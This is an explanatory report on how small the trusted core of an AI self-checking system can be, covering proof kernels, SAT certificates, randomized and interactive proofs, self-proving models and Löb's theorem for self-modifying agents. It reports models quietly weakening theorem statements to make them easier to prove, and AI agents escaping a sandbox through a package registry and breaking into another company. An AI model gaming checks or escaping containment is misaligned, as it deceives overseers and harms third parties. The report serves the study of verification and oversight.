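# How small a trusted core can a self-checking AI system rely on

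## What a trusted core is and what self-checking means

An AI system can give an answer with a formal proof that the answer is right, and a separate program can then check the proof step by step. The *trusted core* of this setup is everything whose failure could make a false result pass as checked. Computer security calls the same idea the trusted computing base. "Trusted" means only that people have to rely on the core, whether or not it deserves their trust. Logicians and programmers have worked at shrinking the core since the first proof-checking programs of the 1960s, and this work has become more pressing now that models write proofs far longer than anyone will read.

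In November 2026 Anthropic's model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that had been unproved for more than 160 years. The proof is 17.4 million lines of Lean, a formal language for machine-checked mathematics. Novaknown's *Machines Verify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof That No Human Has Read* (2026) reports that six checking programs accepted the proof and that no human has read it. Trusting the result requires that at least one of the six programs reliably rejects bad proofs, that the underlying axioms don't contradict one another, and that the statement at the end of the file is the Riemann hypothesis rather than a similar statement. Claude itself doesn't have to be reliable, and could have guessed every line.

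Outsiders can check these points without following the argument. Another of Claude's proofs, from December 2026, concerns Hilbert spaces, which extend ordinary geometry to infinitely many dimensions. It shows that some bounded linear operator on such a space maps no closed subspace into itself, apart from the two trivial ones. For *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026), Go Check Yourself rebuilt the Lean files in isolation and ran three checkers on them. The auditors confirmed that the 55,855 definitions and lemmas behind the result rest only on Lean's three standard axioms. They then unfolded the final statement to make sure it was about Hilbert spaces and not the wider class of Banach spaces, for which mathematicians already had counterexamples.

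A simple example illustrates several terms used in the rest of this report. Suppose an AI writes a program that sorts lists. The *specification* is the formal statement of what the program must satisfy. Here, it requires that for every input, the output is in ascending order and contains the same items as the input. Without the second condition, a program that always returns an empty list would meet the specification. A *theory* is a set of axioms and rules of inference. One example is Peano arithmetic, which has an axiom stating that zero is not the successor of any number. A *proof* is a finite sequence of steps that the theory allows. A proof that the sorting program's output is always in order might use induction, since the empty list is in order and inserting an item at its proper place keeps a list in order.

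A *checker* is any program that accepts or rejects a proof. Peano Lab's *The kernel and the De Bruijn criterion* describes a 234-line checker that is part of a small teaching system for arithmetic. For instance, it accepts a proof of "if A then B" only when the proof contains a derivation of B that may use A as an assumption. Lean is a *proof assistant*, a much larger program with an editor, a library and search procedures that help people or models write proofs. Its *kernel* is the one part that decides whether to accept a proof. A bug in the search procedures can waste time, but the kernel will reject any invalid proof they produce. A *certificate* is a finite object that lets a checker confirm an answer without repeating the search for it. For the answer "8,051 is not prime", the certificate is the pair 83 and 97, and the checker multiplies them to confirm that the product is 8,051.

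### A refutation in two steps

Multiplying two numbers is almost too easy, because the certificate shows something that exists. It is less obvious how a short object could show that something does *not* exist. Philipp (2026), in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, an account of AI agents that wrote verified checkers, gives a case small enough to follow by hand. Take two variables, x and y, each either true or false, and four conditions, or *clauses*:

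1. x or y
2. x or not y
3. not x or y
4. not x or not y

No choice of values satisfies all four. With two variables one can try the four combinations and see that each breaks a clause. With three hundred variables there are more combinations than atoms in the observable universe, so a program known as a SAT solver has to search more cleverly, and at the end it reports "unsatisfiable", a verdict with nothing in it to inspect. Modern solvers therefore also write a certificate. Cruz-Filipe, Heule and colleagues (2016), in *Efficient Certified RAT Verification*, introduced a format for these, LRAT, in which the whole certificate for the four clauses takes two lines. Here 1 stands for x, 2 stands for y, and each 0 closes a list:

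```
5 1 0 1 2 0
6 0 5 3 4 0
```

The first line proposes x alone as clause 5 and gives clauses 1 and 2 as a hint. The checker tests this by assuming that x is false. Clause 1, "x or y", then requires y to be true. But that makes clause 2, "x or not y", false. The assumption contradicts the clauses, so the checker adds x to the list as clause 5.

The second line adds clause 6, which is empty, with the hint 5, 3, 4. An empty clause cannot be true, so deriving one means deriving a contradiction. The checker has nothing to suppose this time. Clause 5 makes x true, and clause 3, "not x or y", then makes y true. Both alternatives in clause 4, "not x or not y", are now false, so the checker accepts.

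For each number in the hint, the checker fetches one clause, strikes out the alternatives already known to be false, and requires that exactly one remain, or none at the last number. An older format, DRAT, leaves out the hints, so its checker has to find the useful clauses itself, which Cruz-Filipe and colleagues identify as the part of checking that takes the most computation. With hints, a program that nobody needs to trust does this search instead of the checker.

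The checker rejects a bad certificate. If the hint in the first line read 1, 3, the checker would again suppose x false and conclude that y is true, but clause 3 contains "not x", which holds under that supposition, so no contradiction would appear and the check would fail. If the formula lacked clause 4, setting both variables to true would satisfy it, and no certificate could reach the empty clause. This is because every clause the checker adds here follows from the ones before it, so values that satisfied the original formula would also have to satisfy the empty clause, which no values can do.

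*Streaming LRAT Certificates into Lean Theorems* (Szeider, 2026) turns this into a test of what belongs in the core. A component is trusted if a fault in it can lead to a false theorem, and "adversarial" if the worst it can do is make the check fail. The solver and the certificate are adversarial. The code that reads the four clauses from a file is in the core, because if it misreads clause 3, the checker may correctly refute a different formula. The routine that prints the verdict, the compiler and the machine are also in the core.

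### Three senses of self-checking

People use "self-checking" for three arrangements whose cores differ enormously.

In the loosest sense of self-checking, a model writes a proof or a program, rereads it, and reports whether it is correct. The trusted core is then the model itself, with many billions of parameters that nobody can audit line by line. The same parameters also produced the answer, so whatever led the model to write a false step may lead it to approve that step.

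In a stricter sense, the model writes a proof and a fixed checker decides. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs*, a 2026 essay, *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026),

 describes the routine at work: over about four days a coding agent wrote 7,800 lines of proof that one stage of a compiler is correct, sending each attempt to the proof assistant Rocq and repairing whatever it rejected. The essay's author wrote no proof code. The core shrinks to the checker and the specification, and how the model found the proof ceases to matter. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) reports a project run on the same terms, in which no human ever reviews a proof and only two questions are left: did it check, and is the statement the intended one?

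The second question needs a safeguard because models sometimes quietly weaken a theorem to make it easier to prove. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* puts unreviewed AI proofs in the same class as deliberately deceptive ones, and recommends a stricter procedure for high-risk uses. A person writes the theorem statement in a file that the prover cannot change. A tool then builds the submitted proof in a sandbox, exports it as plain data, and replays it through one or more checkers outside the sandbox. The tool also compares the statement the proof establishes with the one in the protected file.

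In the most ambitious sense of self-checking, the model also writes the checker. In Philipp's project, the agents wrote an LRAT checker and a proof that whenever it accepts a certificate, the formula is unsatisfiable. The kernel of Isabelle, a proof assistant that dates from 1986, accepted that proof. Without a kernel that the model did not write, the model would be judging its own work. The trusted core consists of that kernel, the definition of "unsatisfiable", and the tools that turn the proved code into a running program.

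### What an accepted proof still depends on

Suppose a checker accepts a proof that a program can never do some forbidden thing, such as break out of its sandbox. In *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁*, Kang and Kim (2026) identify four places where risk remains.

The checker must be sound, meaning that it accepts only valid proofs in its theory, but it is a program and can have bugs. The operating system and hardware also seem to belong in the trusted core, since a fault in either can turn a rejection into an acceptance. Lean's notes on its strictest checking tool include both in the trusted code.

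The theory has to be consistent, because an inconsistent one proves everything, including the safety of unsafe programs. For claims of this kind, consistency is also enough to ensure that what the theory proves is true. Suppose the theory proved the program safe, but some input made it misbehave. Running the program on that input up to the misbehaviour is a finite calculation, and the theory can reproduce any finite calculation, so it would also prove the program unsafe and therefore be inconsistent. Inconsistency is a practical risk too, because users of Lean can add their own axioms and, according to Lean's manual, the software cannot tell whether a new axiom is consistent with the rest.

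The definitions also have to capture what people meant. *Formal verification of the S-two AIR* (2026) gives the example of a proof assistant whose definition of "integer multiplication" describes some other operation. The proof assistant would still accept the theorems that use it. Similarly, if the sandbox's definition of "escape" covered writing files but omitted network requests, code could be proved unable to escape and still make network requests.

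Last, the mathematical model of the program has to match the system that people run. In July 2026, agents built on an unreleased OpenAI model escaped a sandbox, an isolated test environment, and broke into the AI company Hugging Face. They got out through the package registry, a server for fetching software. The sandbox had been tested as if the registry could only fetch packages, but the real registry could also send requests on an agent's behalf. Kang and Kim argue that if OpenAI had proved the system safe as tested, the proof would have been valid and the agents would still have escaped.

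Pure mathematics needs only the first three conditions because its theorems don't describe deployed systems. The Lean Language Reference lists what can still go wrong after the strictest check, and nothing on the list concerns a deployed system. The theory could fail because Lean's logic is unsound, the checker could fail because of a fault in the tool or its sandbox or a bug common to all the checkers, and the definitions could make a theorem statement misleading. People also have to revisit some of the four conditions more often than others. One kernel and one theory serve every proof written in them, but each new system needs its own comparison between model and machine, and an attacker may be making the same comparison.

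### Three ways to count

The size of a trusted core can mean how many lines of code people must trust, how many axioms the proof rests on, or how much a person has to read to know what was proved. *Developments in Formal Proofs* (2014) puts the kernel of HOL Light, an older proof assistant, at about 400 lines, which is very small. Proofs in Lean usually rest on three axioms. Neither figure helps much in predicting the other two measures, and reducing one measure can increase another.

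The axiom count is the easiest measure to misread. One way to turn a SAT certificate into a Lean theorem is to replay every step inside the kernel, which adds no axiom but runs out of memory on large certificates. The alternative is native evaluation, in which Lean runs the checker as compiled code and records the outcome as an axiom. For a single certificate, this raises the count only from three to four, but it adds Lean's compiler and runtime to the trusted code. Rocq has a comparable facility, Szeider notes, which also relies on the compiler but asserts no axiom, so using it leaves the axiom count unchanged.

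Reducing the amount of unproved code can also increase the amount of specification a person has to read. Philipp's agents wrote two checkers for answer-set programming, a way of posing combinatorial problems as logical rules. The slower one has 150 lines of specification and 2,405 lines of unproved code that reads input and drives the program, though the second figure counts whole files and so overstates the trusted code. For the faster one, the agents proved the input reader correct, and the unproved code fell to 335 lines. The specification rose to 1,151 lines, partly because it also has to describe the input format. Whether the faster checker has a smaller trusted core depends on whether one would rather rely on unproved code or on a person reading formal definitions carefully.

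Making a formal proof longer can reduce how much a person has to check. One of Szeider's test cases is the theorem that 18 is the smallest number of people among whom there must be four who all know one another or four who are all strangers. A plain translation of the 18-person case into clauses produces 6,120 clauses, and nobody can tell by looking at them whether they express the right question. Szeider writes the translation in Lean and proves it correct, so a mistake in the translation makes the proof fail. This makes the development longer, but a person only has to read the short statement about 18 people.

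## Which outputs can carry a certificate

A single example can prove some claims. "This program has an exploitable bug" is true if a single input makes the program misbehave, and anyone who has that input can check the claim by running the program. "This sentence has a proof" works the same way, with the proof as the example. Logicians call the example a *witness* and require that checking it always takes finitely many steps.

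Other claims cover every case. "No input makes this program misbehave" is true only if every input is harmless, and there are usually infinitely many inputs. Even a million harmless runs don't prove that the next will be harmless. Kang and Kim follow logicians in calling a claim with a finite witness Σ₁ and a claim about all cases Π₁. Negating a claim of one form gives a claim of the other, so an attacker needs only one harmful input to break a program, while the defender has to show that every input is harmless.

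A real computer has finitely many states, so a defender could in principle list them all. But one kilobyte of memory already has 2⁸¹⁹² possible states, a number with 2,467 digits.

### What a better prover cannot change

Models have become very good at proposing witnesses, but Kang and Kim prove that no model, however good, lets a checker answer questions it couldn't answer before. They call this result *proposer independence*.

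No single program can correctly answer every question in some families, such as "does this sentence have a proof?" A system for such a family can pair a model with a checker, try as many candidates as a computable budget allows, and answer "no" when the budget runs out. Whatever the model and budget, every "yes" is right because the checker has accepted a witness, but the "no" answers are wrong for infinitely many questions.

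To prove this, suppose the system wrongly answered "no" to only finitely many questions. A program could store those questions in a table, answer "yes" to any question listed there, and run the system on the rest. That program would answer every question correctly, which contradicts the assumption that no program can. The argument assumes only that the proposer is a program, so the result holds equally for one that tries candidates in alphabetical order and one trained on every proof ever written. Removing the budget doesn't help either, because the search then runs forever on a question with no witness, and an observer can't distinguish that from a search that hasn't found one yet.

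The theorem applies to infinitely many cases, but not necessarily to most, and a better model does find more witnesses within the same budget. We can only learn how many more by measuring. OpenAI gave an unreleased model roughly four thousand problems and in October 2026 published 722 mathematical manuscripts, many of them with Lean formalizations. Nobody could have predicted that figure from a theorem about checkers. *Finite Certificates for In-Context Determinacy and a Threshold Theory of Emergence* (2026) makes a similar point about models that improve by submitting answers to a sound checker. Everything the checker accepts is correct, but how fast the accepted answers accumulate depends on how the model uses the checker's reasons for rejecting others.

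### How one program can still be proved safe

Undecidability rules out a single procedure that sorts *all* programs into safe and unsafe, but a particular program may still have an ordinary proof of safety.

A warehouse robot runs on a track with numbered positions. It starts at position 0, each command moves it two places left or right, and there is a drop at position 7. Command sequences can be any length, so testing can't cover them all. But the robot is always at an even position, because 0 is even and adding or subtracting 2 keeps an even number even. Since 7 is odd, the robot never reaches the drop.

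"The position is even" is an *invariant*, a property that holds at the start, survives every step, and rules out the forbidden event. A checker only needs to examine the starting state and one step of each kind, and induction covers the rest. Finding the right property is the hard part. "The position is a whole number" also holds at the start and after every step, but it doesn't rule out 7.

A claim about all cases can carry a certificate if someone finds a proof of it, because a finished proof is a finite object. An unsafe program has no proof of safety in a consistent theory, and some safe programs also have none in a given theory, a limit related to Gödel's theorems. Kang and Kim conclude that engineers should design a system that contains an AI agent so that they have a proof of its safety before deployment, instead of building it first and looking for a proof later.

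### Algorithms that justify each answer

Ordinary software can supply certificates too. *Certifying Algorithms* (McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues, 2010) surveys algorithms that return a witness with every output. One example amounts to deciding, from a list of guests and a list of pairs who are enemies, whether everyone can sit at two tables so that no enemies share one.

If the guests can be split between two tables with no enemies at the same table, the seating plan is the certificate. If they can't, the certificate is a ring of enemies with an odd number of members, such as Ann, Bob and Carol, each an enemy of the other two. Guests must alternate between tables around the ring, so an odd number of steps would bring Ann back to the opposite table from the one where she started. The algorithm seats one guest, puts all of that guest's enemies at the other table, and does the same for each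 newly seated guest. If two enemies end up together, it traces the chains of enemies that put each of them there. Those chains, together with the link between the two enemies, contain the odd ring.

A user has to understand why an odd ring rules out a seating plan, but doesn't need to know that such a ring exists whenever no plan does, which is the harder half of the theory.

McConnell and colleagues knew of more than a hundred algorithms like this. They also prove that any deterministic program can supply witnesses with at most a constant-factor slowdown, if the program has been formally proved correct. They admit that the construction is artificial, and proving the program correct is already most of the work. The useful cases are those where someone thought of a natural witness. *Certifying Software Verification* (Beyer, 2025) applies the approach to tools that verify software.

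*Designing Programs that Check Their Work* (Blum and Kannan, 1995) deals with programs that return an answer without a certificate. The checker may run the program on other inputs as well. Under the definition in UC Davis' *Lecture 10*, the checker must always pass a program that is right on every input. If the program is wrong on the input at hand, the checker must report an error with overwhelming probability. If the program is right on this input but wrong on others, the checker may give either verdict. A failed check therefore proves that the program has a bug somewhere, but not that this answer is wrong.

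### Checking a matrix product by chance

The checker for matrix multiplication that Rūsiņš Freivalds published in 1977 is a few lines long. Multiplying two 1,000 by 1,000 matrices (square grids of numbers) by the school method takes 1,000 multiplications for each of the million entries in the result, or a billion in all. Faster methods need more complicated code, and the UC Davis lecture uses them to show why a separate check is worth having.

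Suppose a program reports that A times B is C, where all three are 1,000 by 1,000 matrices. The checker picks a random column v of 1,000 zeros and ones and tests whether A(Bv) equals Cv. Multiplying B by v first avoids forming the product AB, which reduces the work from n³ operations to n², according to *Checking Matrix Multiplication* (Ragab, 2016). Each of the three matrix-by-column products takes a million multiplications, so one check takes 3 million and twenty checks take 60 million, 6% of the billion needed to recompute the product.

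A correct product always passes, while a wrong one passes a single check at most half the time. For example, let A have rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B have rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The true product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but suppose the program returns a matrix C with 51 in the last place. For v = (1, 0), A(Bv) and Cv are both (19, 43), so the check misses the error. For v = (0, 1), A(Bv) is (22, 50) but Cv is (22, 51), so the check fails. Two of the four possible columns v reveal the error.

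In general, if C has a wrong entry in column j, the possible vectors v can be paired so that the two in each pair differ only in position j. The two vectors give different values of A(Bv) − Cv, so at most one of them can give zero. At least half of all choices of v therefore reveal the error, and a wrong product passes twenty independent checks with probability at most 1 in 2²⁰, or 1 in 1,048,576.

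This bound has two conditions that matter when the program is an AI system. First, the checker has to choose v after the answer is fixed, because a model with access to v in advance could construct a wrong product that passes. The trusted core must therefore include the source of random numbers. Second, the bound applies to each submission separately. In the worst case, about one in a million wrong products would pass on average. Using sixty checks instead of twenty brings the chance per submission below one in a billion billion and takes 180 million multiplications in total, still well under a billion.

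### Proof by questioning

A checker that uses randomness can verify more if it can also ask questions. *Probabilistic Proof Systems* (Goldreich, 2008) illustrates this with a story. Athena claims that nectar from the new jars tastes worse than nectar from the old ones, but Zeus can't taste the difference. He has her served a hundred glasses, each from a jar picked at random, and she correctly identifies each as old or new. If the two tasted the same, her chance of doing this would have been 1 in 2¹⁰⁰, so Zeus is convinced.

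An *interactive proof* is a conversation between a powerful, untrusted prover and a weak verifier that tosses coins. It must satisfy *completeness*, meaning that some prover always convinces the verifier when the claim is true, and *soundness*, meaning that every prover, however much computing power it has, fails with at least a fixed probability when the claim is false. Repeating the conversation makes the chance of error as small as one likes. The coin tosses are essential because a prover that could predict all the questions could write down its answers beforehand, and the conversation would be no more powerful than a written certificate.

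The four clauses refuted earlier, "x or y", "x or not y", "not x or y" and "not x or not y", show how a conversation can replace a written refutation. Write true as 1 and false as 0, "not x" as 1 − x, "or" as addition and "and" as multiplication. The clauses become

(x + y)(x + 1 − y)(1 − x + y)(2 − x − y).

This is 0 whenever the values break a clause and positive when they satisfy all four. The clauses are therefore unsatisfiable exactly if the expression adds up to 0 over the four combinations of 0 and 1. The conversation then goes as follows:

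1. The prover adds the expression up over y = 0 and y = 1 and sends the result as a polynomial in x, which is 2x(x + 1)(1 − x)(2 − x). The verifier confirms that its values at x = 0 and x = 1 sum to 0.
2. The verifier picks a random number for x, say 5. The polynomial's value there is 720, so the prover now has to justify that the original expression, with x = 5, sums to 720 over y = 0 and y = 1.
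3. The prover sends a polynomial in y. Its values at 0 and 1 are 360 each, as they should be.
4. The verifier picks a random number for y, say 3, and works out the original expression at x = 5, y = 3 by itself. It gets 144, and accepts if the prover's second polynomial gives 144 too.

If the clauses had been satisfiable, the true sum would have been positive, and the prover would have had to send a false polynomial in the first step. Two different polynomials of degree four agree at no more than four points. If the verifier draws from a million numbers, the false polynomial almost certainly differs from the true one at the number drawn, so the prover has to defend another false claim in the next step. In the last step the verifier does the calculation itself and finds that the prover's claim is false.

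With 300 variables, the verifier needs only 300 rounds. Interactive proofs exist for exactly those problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. But a prover that adds up the expression directly for 300 variables must sum 2³⁰⁰ terms. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) therefore proposes *doubly-efficient* interactive proofs for AI safety, in which the honest prover also runs in a practical amount of time and the verifier's time grows only slightly faster than the input. Soundness still holds against a dishonest prover with unlimited computing power. *iSMC* (2026) builds interactive certification into a model checker, a tool that tests whether a system's possible behaviours satisfy a formal property.

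### Models trained to prove their answers

Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024), in *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, trained a neural network to be the prover. They measure how *self-proving* a model is by how often, on questions drawn from a given distribution, it gives an answer and then convinces a fixed verifier that the answer is correct. They distinguish average accuracy from correctness on a single question. A model that scores 90% on a benchmark may still be wrong on a particular question, but the verifier's soundness applies to each question, regardless of who wrote the answer.

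The test task was finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers up to 10,000. For 212 and 159 the answer is 53, and the proof is the pair 1 and −1, because 1 × 212 − 1 × 159 = 53. The verifier checks this equation and checks that 53 divides both numbers. The equation means that any common divisor of 212 and 159 also divides 53, so none can be larger than 53. The same checks rule out a proof of any false answer in this system.

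The simplest training method, *transcript learning*, has the model imitate examples, each containing a question, its answer and a proof the verifier accepts. In one experiment, the examples also spelled out the intermediate steps of Euclid's algorithm, the standard way to find the proof. *Reinforcement learning from verifier feedback* lets the model write its own proofs and adjusts its parameters only when the verifier accepts one, so the starting model must already succeed some of the time.

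A small model of 6.3 million parameters was right 99.8% of the time when trained only to give answers. With transcript learning, it was right 98.8% of the time but proved only 60.3% of its answers. Reinforcement learning raised the share of answers it proved to 78.3%, in a run that lasted more than a month. Adding the intermediate steps raised that share to 96.0% in about 75 minutes.

Since the verifier accepts no wrong answers, the gap between 98.8% and 60.3% means that the model gave a right answer it couldn't prove on nearly 39% of the questions. About 97% of the answers the verifier rejected were correct, so a rejection here is very weak evidence that the answer is wrong. Soundness doesn't limit how many correct answers the verifier rejects, since a model that never proved anything would still be sound.

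The task is also a toy problem, because a few lines of code find the divisor and its proof every time. Each new skill needs its own verifier and, with these methods, its own trained model. The success rates don't measure how often a model could find certificates for problems people can't already solve.

The training method is used much more widely than the guarantee. Amit and colleagues describe reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, now a common way to train large language models, as an implementation of their method. But a model trained against a checker doesn't necessarily have its answers checked in use. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that most work on verification uses it in training, whereas a self-proving model has to convince a fixed verifier each time it answers. *Trust but Verify* (2026) uses another language model as the verifier, so it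 claims no formal soundness, only that the verdicts separate reliable answers from unreliable ones in experiments.

### Sorting what an AI produces

| Output | Certificate | What a checker can confirm |
|---|---|---|
| A theorem | A formal proof | The statement follows from the axioms |
| A report of a bug | An input | The program misbehaves on it |
| A program with a specification | A proof, often using an invariant | Every run of the modelled program meets the specification |
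| A solver's "unsatisfiable" | A refutation | No values satisfy the clauses |
| A matrix product | None needed | The product is right, up to a chosen probability of error |
| A forecast or empirical claim | None for its truth | The figure follows from the recorded data |
| Advice | None for its soundness | Any calculations it contains |
| A model's report of its own aims | None | What the model outputs on a given input |

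Definitions fix what would make the outputs in the upper rows correct, so a program can test them without looking at the world. If a model forecasts a 70% chance of rain tomorrow, a checker can confirm that 70% follows from the weather records by a stated formula. Kang and Kim argue that no checker can go further, because the true probability depends on the world rather than on definitions. The accuracy of the records and tomorrow's resemblance to the days they cover also depend on the world. Similarly, a checker can recompute the statistics behind a claim that a drug lowers blood pressure, but it can't confirm that the nurses wrote down the right readings.

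Advice has this problem too. Certifying "you should take the job" would also require a formal statement of what counts as a good outcome for that particular person, and people rarely have one.

A checker cannot yet verify a model's report of its own aims, even though the model is itself a program and all its parameters are available, because there is no agreed definition of an aim that the checker could test. Engineers can substitute a definite claim about behaviour, for example that no prompt makes the model issue a command to delete its logs. This claim could in principle be proved, but the proof would cover only log deletion, not anything else the model might be trying to do. *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (2026) offers interactive proofs of statistical claims about a model. These are easier to obtain than a proof about every prompt, but a model that behaves well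 on average may still behave quite differently on rare prompts.

Many useful outputs belong in more than one row. If a model designs a bridge, a checker can confirm that the beams can carry the specified load, but an engineer still has to find out how heavy the traffic will be.

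## What a system can prove about its own soundness

A model that writes both the proofs and the checker still has to rely on a kernel that somebody else wrote. The system could do without that kernel if it could prove that everything its own checker accepts is true. Theorems that Kurt Gödel published in 1931 and Martin Löb in 1955 show that no consistent theory with a modest amount of arithmetic can prove this about its own proofs. People often take the theorems to rule out more than that, so this section separates three claims.

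The claim "this proof is valid" concerns one finite object, so a program can settle it by checking each step, as the LRAT checker did with its two-line refutation.

A checker correctly implements theory T if it accepts only proofs in T. This is a claim about a program, like the claim that the warehouse robot is safe, and it needs a proof because it covers infinitely many inputs. T itself may be strong enough to prove it, and researchers have produced machine-checked proofs of this kind for several checkers.

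"T is sound" means that everything T proves is true, and this is the claim that T cannot prove. It is independent of the claim about the checker. Kang and Kim point out that a checker can faithfully implement a theory that proves falsehoods, and that a buggy checker can accept an invalid proof even when the theory is sound.

Checking outputs one at a time doesn't require a proof that T is sound. Anyone who reasons in T can follow a proof of A in T step by step and arrive at A. But someone who has only been told that the proof exists needs a further belief before relying on A, namely that if T proves A, then A is true. Gödel's and Löb's theorems are about this further belief.

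### Gödel's second theorem

Gödel gave every formula and every proof a code number, much as any computer file can be read as one long binary number. "p is a proof of A in T" is then a relation between p and the code number of A, which a program can test just as it can test whether one number is divisible by another. □A stands for "some number is the code of a proof of A in T". This is itself a sentence of arithmetic, so T may or may not prove it.

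An inconsistent theory proves everything, including 0 = 1, so we can express the consistency of T as the sentence "not □(0 = 1)", called Con(T). Gödel's second incompleteness theorem states that if T is consistent, contains a modest amount of arithmetic, and has axioms that a program can list, then T doesn't prove Con(T).

Soundness is stronger than consistency, since a theory that proves only true statements can't prove 0 = 1. It is also harder to express, because T has no formula that defines truth for all of T's own sentences. Logicians therefore express it as an infinite list with one entry, □A → A ("if T proves A, then A"), for each sentence A. This list is the *reflection principle* for T, and the entry for 0 = 1 is equivalent to Con(T).

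A proof of Con(T) inside T would be bad news in any case. By Gödel's theorem, only an inconsistent theory has one.

### Löb's theorem, line by line

Gödel's theorem leaves open whether T could prove □A → A for some statements A, perhaps for a useful class of them. Löb's theorem shows that T can prove □A → A only if it already proves A. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022), a paper on heuristic arguments in mathematics, puts this in terms of trust: a proof system can trust itself about a statement only when it has already proved it.

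The derivation uses three facts about provability, the *derivability conditions*:

1. If T proves A, then T proves □A. A finished proof is a finite object, and T can reproduce the calculation that checks it.
2. T proves □(A → B) → (□A → □B). Given a proof of "if A then B" and a proof of A, one puts them end to end and adds a step.
3. T proves □A → □□A. This is the first condition again, now proved inside T.

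It also needs a sentence that refers to itself. Gödel showed how to construct such sentences, using a trick like the one that lets a program print its own source code. For any sentence A, there is a sentence L that T proves equivalent to □L → A. In words, L means "if this sentence is provable, then A".

Now suppose that T proves □A → A. Then T proves each of these lines:

1. L → (□L → A), which is half of the equivalence that defines L.
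2. □(L → (□L → A)), by the first condition, since line 1 has a proof.
3. □L → □(□L → A), by the second condition.
4. □L → (□□L → □A), by the second condition again, applied to the right-hand side of line 3.
5. □L → □□L, by the third condition.
6. □L → □A, from lines 4 and 5.
7. □L → A, from line 6 and the supposition that □A → A.
8. L, because line 7 is the sentence that L is equivalent to.
9. □L, by the first condition, since line 8 has a proof.
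10. A, from lines 7 and 9.

The proof uses the supposition only at line 7, and no line depends on what A is about. If A is 2 + 2 = 4, the result is harmless, because T proves A anyway. If A is 0 = 1, the result is Gödel's second theorem: if T proved its own consistency, it would also prove 0 = 1. And if T proved □A → A for every A, it would prove every A, true or false.

The ten-line derivation uses only the three conditions, so it also applies to other readings of □. Let □A mean "the agent knows A". The usual logics of knowledge satisfy the three conditions and add the axiom that whatever is known is true, which is the reflection principle for this reading. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that these logics and the standard logics of belief become inconsistent once an agent can form sentences like L. The affected logics include S5 and KD45, which underlie many models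 of agents in game theory and computer science. The paper also offers two weaker logics that avoid the contradiction.

### An agent that wants to approve its successor

In a 2013 paper on "tiling agents", Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) applied Löb's theorem to self-modifying AI. An agent design *tiles* if an agent built to it can approve a successor of the same design, which can approve another, and so on.

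*Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) gives the clearest version. Its agent has a default action and an untrusted component, the *suggester*, which may propose a different action together with a proof in the theory T that this action is at least as good as the default. The agent checks the proof and takes the proposed action if the proof is valid. Otherwise it takes the default. This design pairs a model with a fixed checker. An outsider who believes T's theorems can conclude that the agent never does worse than its default.

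Now suppose the proposed action is a rewrite that gives the system a better suggester but keeps the same design and the same T. To approve it, the old version has to prove that whatever the new version does will be at least as good as the new version's default. It can prove most of this by inspecting the code, which shows that the new version will either take its default or take an action for which it has found a proof in T that the action is at least as good.

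The remaining step goes from "T proves that the action is at least as good" to "the action is at least as good". That is the reflection principle for statements of this form, and if T proves it, then by Löb's theorem T also proves that *every* action is at least as good as the default. If an agent runs a nuclear reactor and its default is to shut the reactor down, T would prove that withdrawing all the control rods is at least as good. If T is an ordinary consistent theory, the agent can't take this step, so it can't approve the rewrite. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff called this the *Löbian obstacle*.

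The old version can't avoid this problem by working out each future action in advance, because a mind that could predict a smarter successor's actions in detail would already be as smart as the successor. It has to reason about the successor in general terms instead. MIRI's *New report* (2015), which introduces a longer paper by Fallenstein and Soares, calls this limit on prediction the Vingean principle and calls the general reasoning *Vingean reflection*. The old version therefore has to accept all of its successor's proofs without seeing them, like the sealed envelopes.

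The same problem arises between agents. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) considers a machine that acts only on what it can prove in a system S and knows that another agent reasons correctly in S. The machine still can't act on the other agent's conclusions without checking them itself. According to the paper, an easy change to the machine's rules for acting removes both this paradox and the one about trusting itself. For example, the machine could act once it has proved that a statement A *has a proof* in S, without having to conclude A. Engineers do something similar when they replace one proof checker with another. They ask whether the new checker accepts only proofs in the same theory, and treat whether to trust that theory as a separate question.

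Most of what AI developers call self-improvement doesn't run into the obstacle. If a laboratory replaces the model that writes Lean proofs with a stronger one, the same kernel still checks every proof the new model writes.

### Putting off the button

Simply having more faith in its successor can lead the agent to put off acting forever. Fallenstein and Soares give the example of an agent that wants a button pressed and doesn't care when. It can press the button now, or do nothing and be in the same position a moment later. It reasons that if it waits, its next version will either press the button or find a proof that it will get pressed anyway. The button gets pressed in both cases, so the agent concludes that it can wait. Every later version reasons the same way, and none of them ever presses the button.

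They call this the *procrastination paradox*. Formalizing it requires a theory that contains its own reflection principle, but the informal argument requires only that the agent trust its next version enough. An agent that reasons in ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, can't complete the argument, so it presses the button. Here the Löbian obstacle prevents a bad decision, and a remedy for the obstacle has to avoid bringing the paradox back.

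### Trust that runs out

The simplest remedy gives each generation a weaker theory than the one before. The weakest, T₀, is ZFC. T₁ is T₀ plus the axioms "whatever T₀ proves is true", and T₂ and T₃ each extend the theory below them in the same way. No theory in the sequence includes the axioms for its own soundness, so Löb's theorem doesn't apply. All of them are consistent under a standard assumption about very large infinite sets.

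| Version of the agent | Checks proofs in | Can approve a successor that uses |
|---|---|---|
| First | T₃ | T₂ |
| Second | T₂ | T₁ |
| Third | T₁ | T₀ |
| Fourth | T₀ | None, by this argument |

The fourth version can still check proofs, but it can never approve a replacement this way. Each version can also prove less than the one before it. For example, the third version can prove that ZFC is consistent, but the fourth can't.

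Fallenstein and Soares start from T₇, which allows seven rewrites; starting from T₁₀₀₀ would allow a thousand. One could also combine all the theories T₀, T₁, T₂ and so on into a single theory that proves each of them sound. An agent using the combined theory could choose any number of further rewrites, but once it picks a successor theory, say T₅₀₀, only 500 more rewrites are possible.

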